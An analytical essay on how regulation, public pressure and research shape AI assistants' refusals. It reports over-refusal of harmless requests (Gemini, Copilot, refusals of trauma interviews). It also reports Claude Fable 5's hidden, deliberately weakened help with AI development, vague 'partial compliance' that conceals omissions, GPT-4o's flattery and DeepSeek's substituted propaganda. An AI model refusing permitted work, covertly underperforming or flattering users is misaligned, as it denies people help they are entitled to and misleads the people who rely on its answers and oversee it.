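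The case for applying the extra duties in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) to all of ChatGPT, including chat, seems fairly strong, because chat and search share a window and the same model can write both kinds of answer. But the DSA's threshold is based on the number of people who use a search engine, and OpenAI's figure covers only those who use search. If one part passing the threshold brought the whole product under the extra duties, it would hardly matter which part the Commission had counted.

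The legal answer may affect refusals less than it seems. If OpenAI retrains the model to handle questions about self-harm more carefully in search, the change will probably affect ordinary chat as well. The answer matters more to outside auditors and researchers, because it could determine how much of ChatGPT they are entitled to examine.

Before ChatGPT's designation under the DSA, Çetin and colleagues identified a wider gap in EU law. The AI Act is a product safety law focused on checks before release, while the DSA covers services in operation and is designed mostly for users' posts. A platform can take down a post after a complaint, but an AI company has to prevent or redirect a bad answer as the model produces it. They recommended combining the two approaches for every AI search product, however a company packages it. The designation extends DSA supervision to ChatGPT but not to smaller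 assistants.

### Duties without a list of banned answers

From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses in areas including illegal content, elections, public security, children, and users' physical and mental well-being. It must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. If it breaks the rules, the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

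Researchers will also get new rights to data. Those vetted by regulators can request internal data to study these risks, and others, including people at non-profits, can request data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, is already using vetted-researcher access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect similar questions about which publishers ChatGPT cites. OpenAI, which only recently decided to bring ads to users across Europe, will also have to publish a searchable repository of them.

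The DSA requires OpenAI to reduce the risks, but none of these duties lists answers that ChatGPT must refuse. The company can largely choose its own methods, subject to the Commission's view of whether it has done enough. To reduce a risk to elections, for example, OpenAI could make ChatGPT cite official sources, improve its choice of web pages, or stop it from answering questions about candidates.

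Companies may be tempted to make their assistants refuse, because they can easily show an auditor that they have blocked a subject. The closest precedent is Microsoft's experience with Copilot. In March 2024 the European Commission asked Microsoft and several other companies how they were handling the risks that generative AI posed to elections, and in May it threatened Microsoft with fines if it didn't supply missing information about Bing. Before the European elections that June, AI Forensics found that a filter made Copilot refuse most English questions about them. The timing suggests that the Commission's pressure may have prompted the filter, but researchers had also publicly criticised Copilot's wrong answers about earlier elections, so Microsoft had other reasons to be cautious. The filter also caught far more English prompts than German ones, which doesn't suggest a careful assessment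 of risk.

The DSA also gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too many requests. The risks OpenAI must assess include harm to fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression and information. If ChatGPT refused to discuss any election, it might spread fewer false claims, but OpenAI would have to explain why it had also denied millions of people accurate answers. How the Commission will weigh these two risks is unknown because the duties haven't started to apply.

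### Rules elsewhere

Other governments have written rules that bear more directly on what assistants say.

| Rule | Status | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Keep prohibited political and other content out of answers |
| UK Online Safety Act | Illegal-content duties since March 2025; child-safety duties since July 2025 | Reduce illegal content and children's exposure to harmful material |
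| New York's law on AI companions | In force since November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help |
| California's law on companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 | Prevent self-harm content; extra protection for minors |
| US order on "ideologically neutral" models | Signed July 2025; guidance issued December 2025 | Keep ideological bias out of models that federal agencies buy |

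China's measures come closest to a list of things to refuse. A company that offers generative AI to the public there must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites the overthrow of the state, harms the country's image or promotes separatism, along with material that many other countries restrict. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies should keep a bank of at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and make sure that it refuses at least 95% of them. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

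Google could confine its Chinese filtering to google.cn, but Chinese AI companies release many of their models for download worldwide, with some of the restrictions built in. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre even when people ran it on their own computers. The next month Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a version it had retrained to answer such questions. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can undo the restrictions, but most users will use the model unmodified.

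The American state laws concern companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship, although the laws' definitions could also cover some general assistants. California's law requires operators to have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. New York requires a similar procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that the companion isn't human.

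These laws allow safe completions, as long as the chatbot doesn't encourage self-harm. But California lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which may lead some companies to end the conversation instead.

In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy. An assistant can still give general information about anxiety, but the company behind it has to decide when a sympathetic conversation becomes therapy. The cautious choice is to end such conversations early.

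Britain's Online Safety Act predates most of these concerns and covers assistants unevenly. In November 2024 Ofcom, the regulator, explained that the Act applies to AI tools that search several websites and to services where users share chatbots or their output with one another. A chatbot that does neither could fall outside most of the Act, a problem similar to the EU's hybrid problem. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by making all chatbot providers follow the rules on illegal content.

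### Governments that want fewer refusals

Several governments have asked for assistants to be less cautious, and even the Chinese standard limits how often a model may refuse. It calls for a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. An assistant that avoided trouble by declining to discuss China at all would fail. Search regulators had little need for such a rule, since a search engine that returned nothing for ordinary questions would lose its users anyway.

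In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the companion chatbot law and vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. The stricter bill would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots weren't foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom feared that companies would respond by shutting minors out completely. Later that month, Character.AI announced a ban on open-ended chats for minors, even though the bill had been vetoed.

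The US government made its clearest demand on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Trump complained, for example, of a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races.

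The White House budget office issued guidance on Trump's order in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. The order covers only what the government buys, and companies can meet much of it by disclosing things like their system prompts and evaluations. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it simpler to train one model that satisfies the government than to maintain two, and the public would then get the same answers as the government. The order also requires somebody to decide what counts as neutral. Trump named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out, and another president could use the same power to name a different one.

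State officials have made political demands too, and a chatbot's refusal to answer doesn't always satisfy them. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft after a report that chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot, Copilot, had declined to give a ranking.

In early 2026 the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged that designation in court. The dispute was over the terms of a government contract, so it didn't directly affect what Claude tells the public.

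Federal and state demands could also conflict. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told officials to identify any that require models to alter truthful answers. He also asked for a federal law to override state rules, but said it should leave in place those that protect children. The companion chatbot laws therefore look less likely to be overridden than most, at least where they concern minors.

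## What have users, the press and campaigners changed?

Public pressure on a search engine often follows the same sequence. Somebody publishes an embarrassing result, and the company says that an algorithm, not an employee, chose it. The company then does nothing, fixes that one result or writes a general rule. This can happen without a new law, although a company may move faster if it expects one.

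### Results that embarrassed Google

In 2004 a Google search for "Jew" often put Jew Watch, an antisemitic site, at the top. Tens of thousands of people signed a petition asking Google to remove it. Google replied that its software ranked pages automatically and that it would not change the rankings by hand. It left the site in its index and added a note to the results page explaining how such results come about.

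In December 2016 the British journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported that the top result for "did the holocaust happen" was a page of Holocaust denial on Stormfront. Google first responded much as it had in 2004, saying that listing a hate site did not mean endorsing it. But before the end of the month it changed its ranking so that the page lost the top place. The following March it gave its raters the "Upsetting-Offensive" category, and it was probably no coincidence that the example was a search for Holocaust history. The 2004 complaint had been very similar, but the 2016 one came a month after a US presidential election that had made false information online a major news story.

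Complaints about too much filtering could take longer to succeed. "Bisexual" was on the list of blocked terms that *2600* published in 2010, and Google didn't unblock it until September 2012, after pressure from bisexual organisations. Anyone could still get results by pressing Enter, so most people had little reason to complain.

Campaigners had an easier time when they could point to an existing Google rule. In 2014 NARAL, an American abortion-rights group, reported that 79% of the ads it reviewed on searches for abortion clinics broke Google's policy against deceptive advertising, and that searchers were seeing ads for centres that oppose abortion. Google removed some of the ads. In 2019, after more bad press, it began requiring advertisers on such searches to state whether they provide abortions.

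### From stolen photographs to a general rule

On 31 August 2014 almost 200 private pictures of celebrities, many of them nude, appeared online. Google soon removed most of the results that linked directly to them. A lawyer for some of the celebrities still threatened to sue for $100 million, saying Google had been far too slow.

Celebrities with lawyers could use copyright complaints, at least for photographs they had taken themselves. Those complaints didn't help a woman whose former boyfriend had taken and posted the picture, because he owned the copyright. Campaigners against "revenge porn" had been making this point for years. In June 2015 Google announced that it would delist nude or sexually explicit images published without the consent of the person shown, if that person asked. Google described this, like its removal of bank account numbers, as a narrow exception to the principle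 that search should reflect the whole web.

The celebrity scandal wasn't the only reason for the exception, since Reddit and Twitter had adopted similar rules earlier that year. Google has since expanded the exception, and it now also demotes sites that carry a lot of such material.

### The protests over google.cn

Google's filtering in China drew far more organised protest but changed much less. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, condemned it, and on Valentine's Day 2006 activists held a "mass breakup with Google". Google had chosen to filter, so it couldn't blame an algorithm, and it defended filtered results as better than none.

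The protests didn't end the filtering, and Google gave other reasons when it stopped in 2010. The protesters did get a voluntary code on how to handle government demands, when Google, Yahoo and Microsoft joined human rights groups in the Global Network Initiative in 2008. A boycott by people outside China did Google little harm, and giving in to it could have meant losing its Chinese service. The employees who objected to Dragonfly in 2018 had more leverage, because Google needed them to build its products.

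### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 users found that Gemini seemed to avoid drawing white people, even when asked for Vikings, British kings or Nazi soldiers. Quartz reported that many accused Google of tuning the chatbot to advance a political agenda, while Google called the results a mistake. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people, and the feature was still off more than five weeks later.

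Google gave a franker explanation than blaming its algorithm. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive then in charge of search, wrote that Google had tuned Gemini's image feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. He added that the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests, so users were complaining about both the wrong images and the refusals.

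Google brought the feature back in late August 2024 with a new image model, at first only for paying customers. The feature still would not produce photorealistic images of identifiable people, or any images of children. In the meantime, Gemini had also become very cautious in its text answers. In a small test published by Quartz, it declined to answer 10 of 20 controversial questions, including "Where is Gaza", while the next most cautious chatbots declined 3. The test can't show that the scandal caused this caution, and Google may have had other reasons for it in an election year.

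The episode still affected politics long after Google had replaced the image model. In his July 2025 order on "woke AI", President Trump complained of a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings. The screenshots had helped to justify a rule for every company that sells language models to the US government.

### Harmful answers

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Staff had written and approved the document, so Meta could not easily blame its software. Meta called the passages errors and deleted them after Reuters asked about them. By the end of the month it said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. It said it was also training them not to talk to teenagers about self-harm, suicide or eating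 disorders, which went well beyond what Reuters had exposed. Meta was under pressure from more than the press by then, because a senator had opened an investigation and the Raines had sued OpenAI.

In January 2026 users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were using xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Less than a week later it said it would stop Grok from editing any photographs to show real people in revealing clothes. xAI took a couple of weeks to make a rule on intimate images, while Google had taken years. But Grok was making the pictures itself, and Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked it.

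### When users objected to the limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June 2026. Its system card, a 319-page safety document, disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. This limit was "not visible to the user", although Fable 5 openly passed risky questions about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model. Anthropic estimated that the limit on AI development help would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

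Within hours, AI researchers were furious about Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5's capabilities (Goldman, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called them "secret sabotage". Some former Anthropic employees and safety experts who usually side with the company also criticised the policy. The next day Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go openly to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026).

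Anthropic made the restriction visible but did not remove it. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this kind of refusal altogether (Willison, 2026). The change does not address a more basic objection from Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while denying that use to everyone else.

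The complaints about biology were less angry but lasted longer. At launch Fable 5 handed almost every biology question to a weaker model, which became a running joke, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August Anthropic rewrote the rules its classifiers follow, which cut these handovers by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists lab results and symptoms among the subjects that should now no longer trigger a handover. Virology and toxicology stayed restricted because Anthropic had found that the model could significantly help someone trying to make biological weapons.

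Before the jokes, Anthropic had written in its launch announcement that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and that it aimed to reduce false positives, so the jokes didn't give it the idea for this change. They may have made the company act sooner, or affected which questions it dealt with first.

### Why the pressure runs both ways

Searchers rarely notice a missing page, but an assistant's refusal is text, often with a reason, and a user can post a screenshot of it as easily as one of a harmful answer. It also reads like a statement from the company. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, quotes Claude Opus 4 refusing to write material criticising a government, partly because doing so might put people at risk. A reader could easily take that as Anthropic's view of political protest.

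A company can face complaints that the same filter blocks too much and too little. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) relays claims that an August update made the Gemini app block innocent fiction and a question about document formatting while letting explicit images through. The site is anonymous and relies heavily on forum posts, so this is weak evidence about Gemini. But the combination is plausible, because a filter that reacts to single words will tend to make both kinds of mistake.

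Users who dislike refusals can also switch to another chatbot. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) modelled people's choices between chatbots and found that the stricter policies of the big proprietary models let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts.

### What people say they want

When polled, the public says it wants assistants to refuse many requests. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) surveyed 1,082 adult US citizens online from 1 to 5 April. It asked whether "publicly available AI tools should or should not be allowed" to do various things, and showed each person a random 10 of the 15 items. The table gives 11 of the 15.

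| Item | Should not be allowed | Should be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit content of children | 92% | 2% |
| Instructions for making illegal drugs | 86% | 4% |
| Instructions for, or encouragement of, self-harm | 86% | 4% |
| Hate speech against protected groups | 85% | 5% |
| Instructions for making weapons | 76% | 7% |
| "Undressed" images of real adults | 76% | 11% |
| Recommending how people should vote | 73% | 8% |
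| Definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans | 59% | 18% |
| Medical information without a definitive diagnosis | 54% | 27% |
| Personalised legal advice | 45% | 27% |
| Advice on investments and finance | 34% | 39% |

The margin of error was 3.9 points for the whole sample and would be somewhat larger for each item, but this hardly matters for most of the table.

A majority in the survey would forbid an assistant to give medical information even without a diagnosis. Taken literally, that would rule out telling someone the normal range for a liver test. Yet 30% of those asked had already used AI for health advice, and another 22% would consider it. Some of the opposition presumably comes from people who don't use these tools, since 31% of the sample never did. The wording also matters, because "should not be allowed" suggests a ban and respondents had no middle option, such as a general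 answer with advice to see a doctor.

### How users rate refusals

People using a chatbot are much less fond of refusals. The largest study of their ratings is *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025). It uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them and applied it to 49,938 single-prompt comparisons.

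Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to current prices, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Ethical refusals won 4% of their comparisons with ordinary answers. Users were more forgiving when the prompt was clearly sensitive, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed their request.

Pasch's explanation is that users can feel judged by an ethical refusal, whereas a technical one shows only a limitation of the model. That may be right, but the two kinds of refusal are responses to different prompts, and the win rates don't adjust for this. Visitors to Chatbot Arena are also there to test models, and they aren't the ones harmed if a dangerous answer reaches someone else.

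Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether users continued a conversation after a refusal, rather than how they voted. Because a model's answers are partly random, it sometimes refuses one prompt and answers another that is almost identical. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment, comparing how often users sent another message in each case. He had precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

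Sending another message is an imperfect sign of satisfaction, because someone who gets a good answer may leave happy and someone who gets a refusal may stay to argue. Kireyev thinks such persistence explains why the users of one model, unlike those of the others, seemed more likely to continue after a refusal.

How an assistant refuses also affects users' satisfaction. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, a 2026 experiment, found that explaining an occasional refusal raised average satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91. Participants were still less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers, which is worrying for a company that trains its models on users' approval.

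In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 Americans rated answers to questions that came with an assigned motive, some innocent and some malicious. They liked full answers best whatever the motive. Among the alternatives, they preferred "partial compliance", a general answer without usable details, which had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. But the software that scores answers during training often ranked partial compliance last.

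Partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, means giving a deliberately vague answer without disclosing that anything is missing. This is uncomfortably close to what Anthropic did to AI researchers with Fable 5. People may prefer a weakened answer to an open refusal as long as they don't know it is weakened, but may resent it far more than a refusal once they find out. A safe completion with a notice that something was left out avoids this problem, though it might score a little worse in an experiment like this one.

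### Which complaints last

Complaints seem most likely to produce a lasting rule when they describe a type of case that a company can recognise without settling an argument. Google can remove an intimate picture because the person in it objects, without deciding whether the picture is true, important or offensive. The gist of Grush's column *I used to love Claude* (2026) is that Claude misreads the user's intent. That complaint may be just as fair, but it is hard to turn into a rule, so the most a company can do is adjust its model and hope that users notice.

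Companies also give way more readily when they have less to lose. Anthropic gave way within a day because it could disclose a limit affecting 0.03% of its traffic and still keep the limit. Google would have had to risk the whole Chinese market to satisfy the google.cn protesters. But these are all famous cases, and complaints that got nowhere mostly leave no record, so public pressure probably fails more often than these cases suggest.

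Rules also last longer when people keep pressing for them after news coverage fades. The campaign over intimate images eventually reached Congress, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives websites that host users' posts 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request. People who want fewer refusals have rarely won anything as binding. Anthropic's looser biology rules, for example, are a classifier setting that the company could tighten again at any time without breaking a promise.

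## Are assistants refusing more or less than they did?

Some of the best-known assistants were refusing fairly ordinary questions less than 18 months after ChatGPT came out. Search engines, by contrast, started with few restrictions and added more over time.

In spring 2024, Zeff and Germain put 20 controversial questions to five chatbots for *We Tested AI Censorship*. Gemini declined 10 and Grok declined none. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all declined the same three: which porn sites are most popular in the United States, how to hotwire a car, and how to extract the drug DMT. Anyone could find much of this information with a Google search, so Google's chatbot was stricter than its search engine.

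Twenty awkward questions can't establish a refusal rate, but the companies differed so much in how often they refused that no single company can represent the industry. The answers the chatbots did give were often similar, and ChatGPT and Grok described China's treatment of the Uyghurs in almost the same words. Zeff and Germain suspected that companies were copying each other to avoid attention, although training on similar text could also explain the similarity.

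### OpenAI's published rules

The Model Spec, first released in May 2024, is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI published a major revision on 12 February 2025, about three weeks after President Trump took office. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) endorses "intellectual freedom" and says that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", as long as the model doesn't cause significant harm. The model should still never give detailed instructions for building a bomb, but it should answer politically and culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully.

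OpenAI also tried to gather every reason for refusing into one part of its Model Spec. That makes over-refusal easier to identify, because a refusal for any other reason is a mistake by OpenAI's own standard. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the main categories. OpenAI prohibited only sexual content involving minors. It restricted hazardous information and sensitive personal data, but the model could translate or rework either if the user supplied it. It allowed erotica and gore in some contexts.

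OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in the current version, dated 29 October 2026. One of them is minimising harm, which means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of what the model does (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the absolute limits unchanged and the two versions similar in practice. The rewrite therefore probably changed fewer refusals than its new structure might suggest.

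Over-refusal may be harder to identify when models rely on judgement rather than specific rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. If a model refuses in one of those situations, an outsider has no specific rule to compare the refusal with. This problem is greater with Claude because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic's constitution for it emphasises character and virtue over rules.

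A published policy is also only a statement of what a company wants. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between such documents and what models do, and gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 rules, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). Tracking changes in refusals therefore requires testing models as well as reading policies.

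### What safe completions changed

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to answer a prompt in full if they classified it as harmless and to refuse it otherwise. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this works badly when the user's intent is unclear. Many questions about biology and cybersecurity have a safe general answer and a detailed one that could help an attacker.

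With GPT-5, OpenAI began to judge the answer instead. During training, it penalizes answers that break its safety policy, more heavily for more serious breaches, and rewards answers that stay within the policy for being helpful. The model can earn that reward by doing what the user asked, or by declining and offering useful alternatives.

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives an example in which GPT-5 withheld more than the older model o3. A user wanted the exact electrical specifications for setting off fireworks from a distance. The older model took the request as innocent and did the calculations. GPT-5 declined to give the figures, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. OpenAI says safe-completion training encourages models to be "more conservative about potentially unsafe content even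 when they do comply".

OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, and that its unsafe answers were less severe. However, OpenAI scored helpfulness only for safe answers. If its graders considered o3's fireworks calculations unsafe, o3 got no credit for helping someone who really was planning a display.

GPT-5's reply in this example is also hard to classify. It begins with "Sorry" and then offers several kinds of help. A program that searches for apologies would count it as a refusal, but a user who only wanted to know where to start might not.

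### Asking models to repeat Wikipedia

The best evidence of change over time comes from AI Watchman, the monitoring system Dai and colleagues used to detect GPT-5's new refusals on medication abortion. They took 401 social issues from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 subjects that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched these 421 topics to 3,121 English Wikipedia pages, used the same version of each page throughout, and machine-translated them all into Chinese.

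About every two weeks, the program sent the models each of the Wikipedia pages, preceded by the words "repeat after me". It counted a reply as a refusal if the reply contained an error code or a listed phrase such as "I can't repeat". Few Wikipedia pages contain anything an AI company would want to forbid, so the test mostly measures over-refusal.

The table gives the rates for all pages and for the pages on the 20 Chinese topics.

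| System | All pages | Chinese topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's separate moderation filter | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, which fits OpenAI's claim that it had reduced refusals. But 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates would be roughly 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. Most of the apparent improvement could therefore come from GPT-5 refusing less often to repeat long articles.

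The models' stated reasons aren't reliable either. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, citing its "extraordinary length" as one reason, yet it repeated a longer article in more than 380 cases in the data. Some of the refusals that mentioned length may have been about the subject instead, so the difference between the two models on sensitive subjects is uncertain and might be very small.

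OpenAI's moderation filter made a different kind of mistake. Of the pages it flagged, 81.5% were flagged for violence, including an account of the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Dai and colleagues combined this filter with the GPT models to imitate what a ChatGPT user would see, but they couldn't test the ChatGPT website directly.

### Israel and abortion

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Each topic has about ten pages, so the rise is roughly four more refusals. GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no such increase. OpenAI didn't announce a change, and a response to the intense news coverage of the war in Gaza at the time would presumably have affected GPT-5, its newest model, too.

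The abortion refusals began in the week of 2 September. GPT-5's refusal rate rose from 0% to 20% because it started refusing two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". It cited "potentially dangerous procedural details" for one and medical instructions or dosages for the other. GPT-4.1's rate reached 30% the following week.

Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so Dai and colleagues ran some of the prompts another 100 times on GPT-4.1. It explicitly refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had repeated that page before. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page they included for comparison. The change is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

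They don't show what caused it. Texas legislators passed a bill on 3 September letting private individuals sue people who distribute abortion medication, and OpenAI may have been worried about the law. The company might equally have adjusted a general rule on medical instructions that happened to affect these pages. The timing is a good reason to ask OpenAI for an explanation.

### What a repetition test misses

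A model might refuse to copy a long page on abortion but readily explain how the medication works, or repeat a page on suicide perfectly but respond badly to a suicidal user. The prompts leave out personal circumstances, follow-up questions and any sign of what the user intends to do, all of which a provider's policy on self-harm or weapons has to address.

The test also handles safe completions poorly. A summary that leaves out dangerous details could satisfy someone who had asked a question, but it can't count as repeating the page. AI Watchman records a refusal if the assistant says it can't repeat the text, but may not if the assistant substitutes a summary without saying so, or stops halfway and asks whether to continue.

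The most worrying example is DeepSeek, which in February 2025 refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on Taiwan. By April it was replying with its own text, which described Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China". Under AI Watchman's method this no longer counted as a refusal, although the user still did not get the page.

### What models leave out about politicians

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) measured both that kind of omission and open refusals in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They defined "hard censorship" as an error message, a stock reply or a refusal in the model's own words, and "soft censorship" as leaving out something important. They used both terms without assuming that a company had acted deliberately.

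Researchers analysed 14 models from 2024, including American, Chinese and Russian ones. They prompted each model with "Tell me about" and the name of each of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported. Of the 156,486 replies, 3.3% were refusals. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia, while DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often about people born in China.

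Among the Western models, Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often, especially when asked about people born in the United States and other developed countries. A different version of Gemini with most filters off refused much less. The filters are the obvious explanation, but the change of version may also have contributed.

To detect soft censorship, another AI model checked whether each reply mentioned that the person had advanced or harmed human rights, the UN's development goals or the prevention of international crimes. If at least 80% of the models mentioned a particular point about someone, leaving it out counted as soft censorship. In English, for example, at least 80% of the models linked each of 310 figures from one group of developed countries to a particular crime. GPT-4o omitted such a crime for 9% of them.

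Baidu's assistant Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out points that other models included. Counting only its refusals would make it look quite open. The omission result is uncertain, however, because the models reached the 80% agreement on crimes for only nine of the 57 Chinese figures. Wenxiaoyan also gave short answers, which naturally leave more out. Claude's answers were short too, and it also had one of the higher omission rates. Most of the 14 models were Western, so the method may also treat a Western consensus as the complete account.

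Even the count of refusals includes some dubious cases. The AI evaluator classified as a refusal one reply in which Gemini pointed out that two famous people were called Michael Collins. That reply seems more like a request for clarification.

### Books and warnings in 2026

In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) found that only 30 of 40,800 answers from six models, or 0.07%, were refusals. In February 2026, they asked each model 17 questions about each of 400 books. Half were books that people had asked American schools or libraries to restrict, such as *Gender Queer* and *Lolita*, and half had no record of such a challenge.

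The models gave warnings instead, using phrases such as "mature content" in 44.6% of answers about the challenged books and 33.3% of answers about the others. They also mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of answers about challenged books, although Yu and colleagues estimated that only about 65% of those books contain any. A parent who relied on these answers could wrongly conclude that a controversial book was explicit.

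Some of the difference in warnings comes from the questions themselves. The largest gap, 19 percentage points, followed a request for a library catalogue note explaining why a book had been challenged. A model can hardly answer that without mentioning explicit content or adult themes, and the software counted such phrases as warnings. Yu and colleagues also describe a shift from refusals to warnings. The six models rarely refused these questions in early 2026, but the study collected answers at only one time, so it can't show how often earlier models refused.

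### Why the rates don't make a trend

Put in order, several of these studies seem to show refusals almost disappearing.

| Test | Period | Request | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeff and Germain | Spring 2024 | Answer 20 controversial questions | 0% to 50% |
| Noels and colleagues | Models from 2024 | Describe political figures | 3.3% |
| Dai and colleagues | Summer 2025 | Repeat Wikipedia pages | 1.2% to 3.9% |
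| Yu and colleagues | February 2026 | Discuss 400 books | 0.07% |

The fall from 50% to 0.07% is mostly due to differences in the questions asked. Zeff and Germain chose subjects that companies might want to avoid, while Yu and colleagues asked about legally published books, half of which had no record of challenges.

Models can still refuse very often when the task is harder. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models refused 44% of requests on average, even though the researchers had explained their purpose. The models often objected to graphic descriptions, and they almost always refused when an interview contained a racial slur, even if the speaker wasn't using it as an insult. If the 44% figure were added to the end of the table, the table would show a steep rise in refusals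 instead of a steep fall.

Researchers count refusals in different ways. Dai and colleagues and Yu and colleagues searched for set phrases, while Noels and colleagues used an AI evaluator to identify refusals in a model's own words. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that an AI judge worked better than a keyword search. But the study ran the judge twice and recorded a refusal if either run detected one, which tends to raise the count.

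Mixed answers are especially hard to classify. In one example from *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), an assistant declined to write a tweet mocking people for their appearance, gender or ethnicity but offered to write a respectful one. A keyword search labelled the reply partial, and an AI judge then changed the label to refusal. As companies train models to give more mixed answers, the refusal rate will depend more on how researchers classify them.

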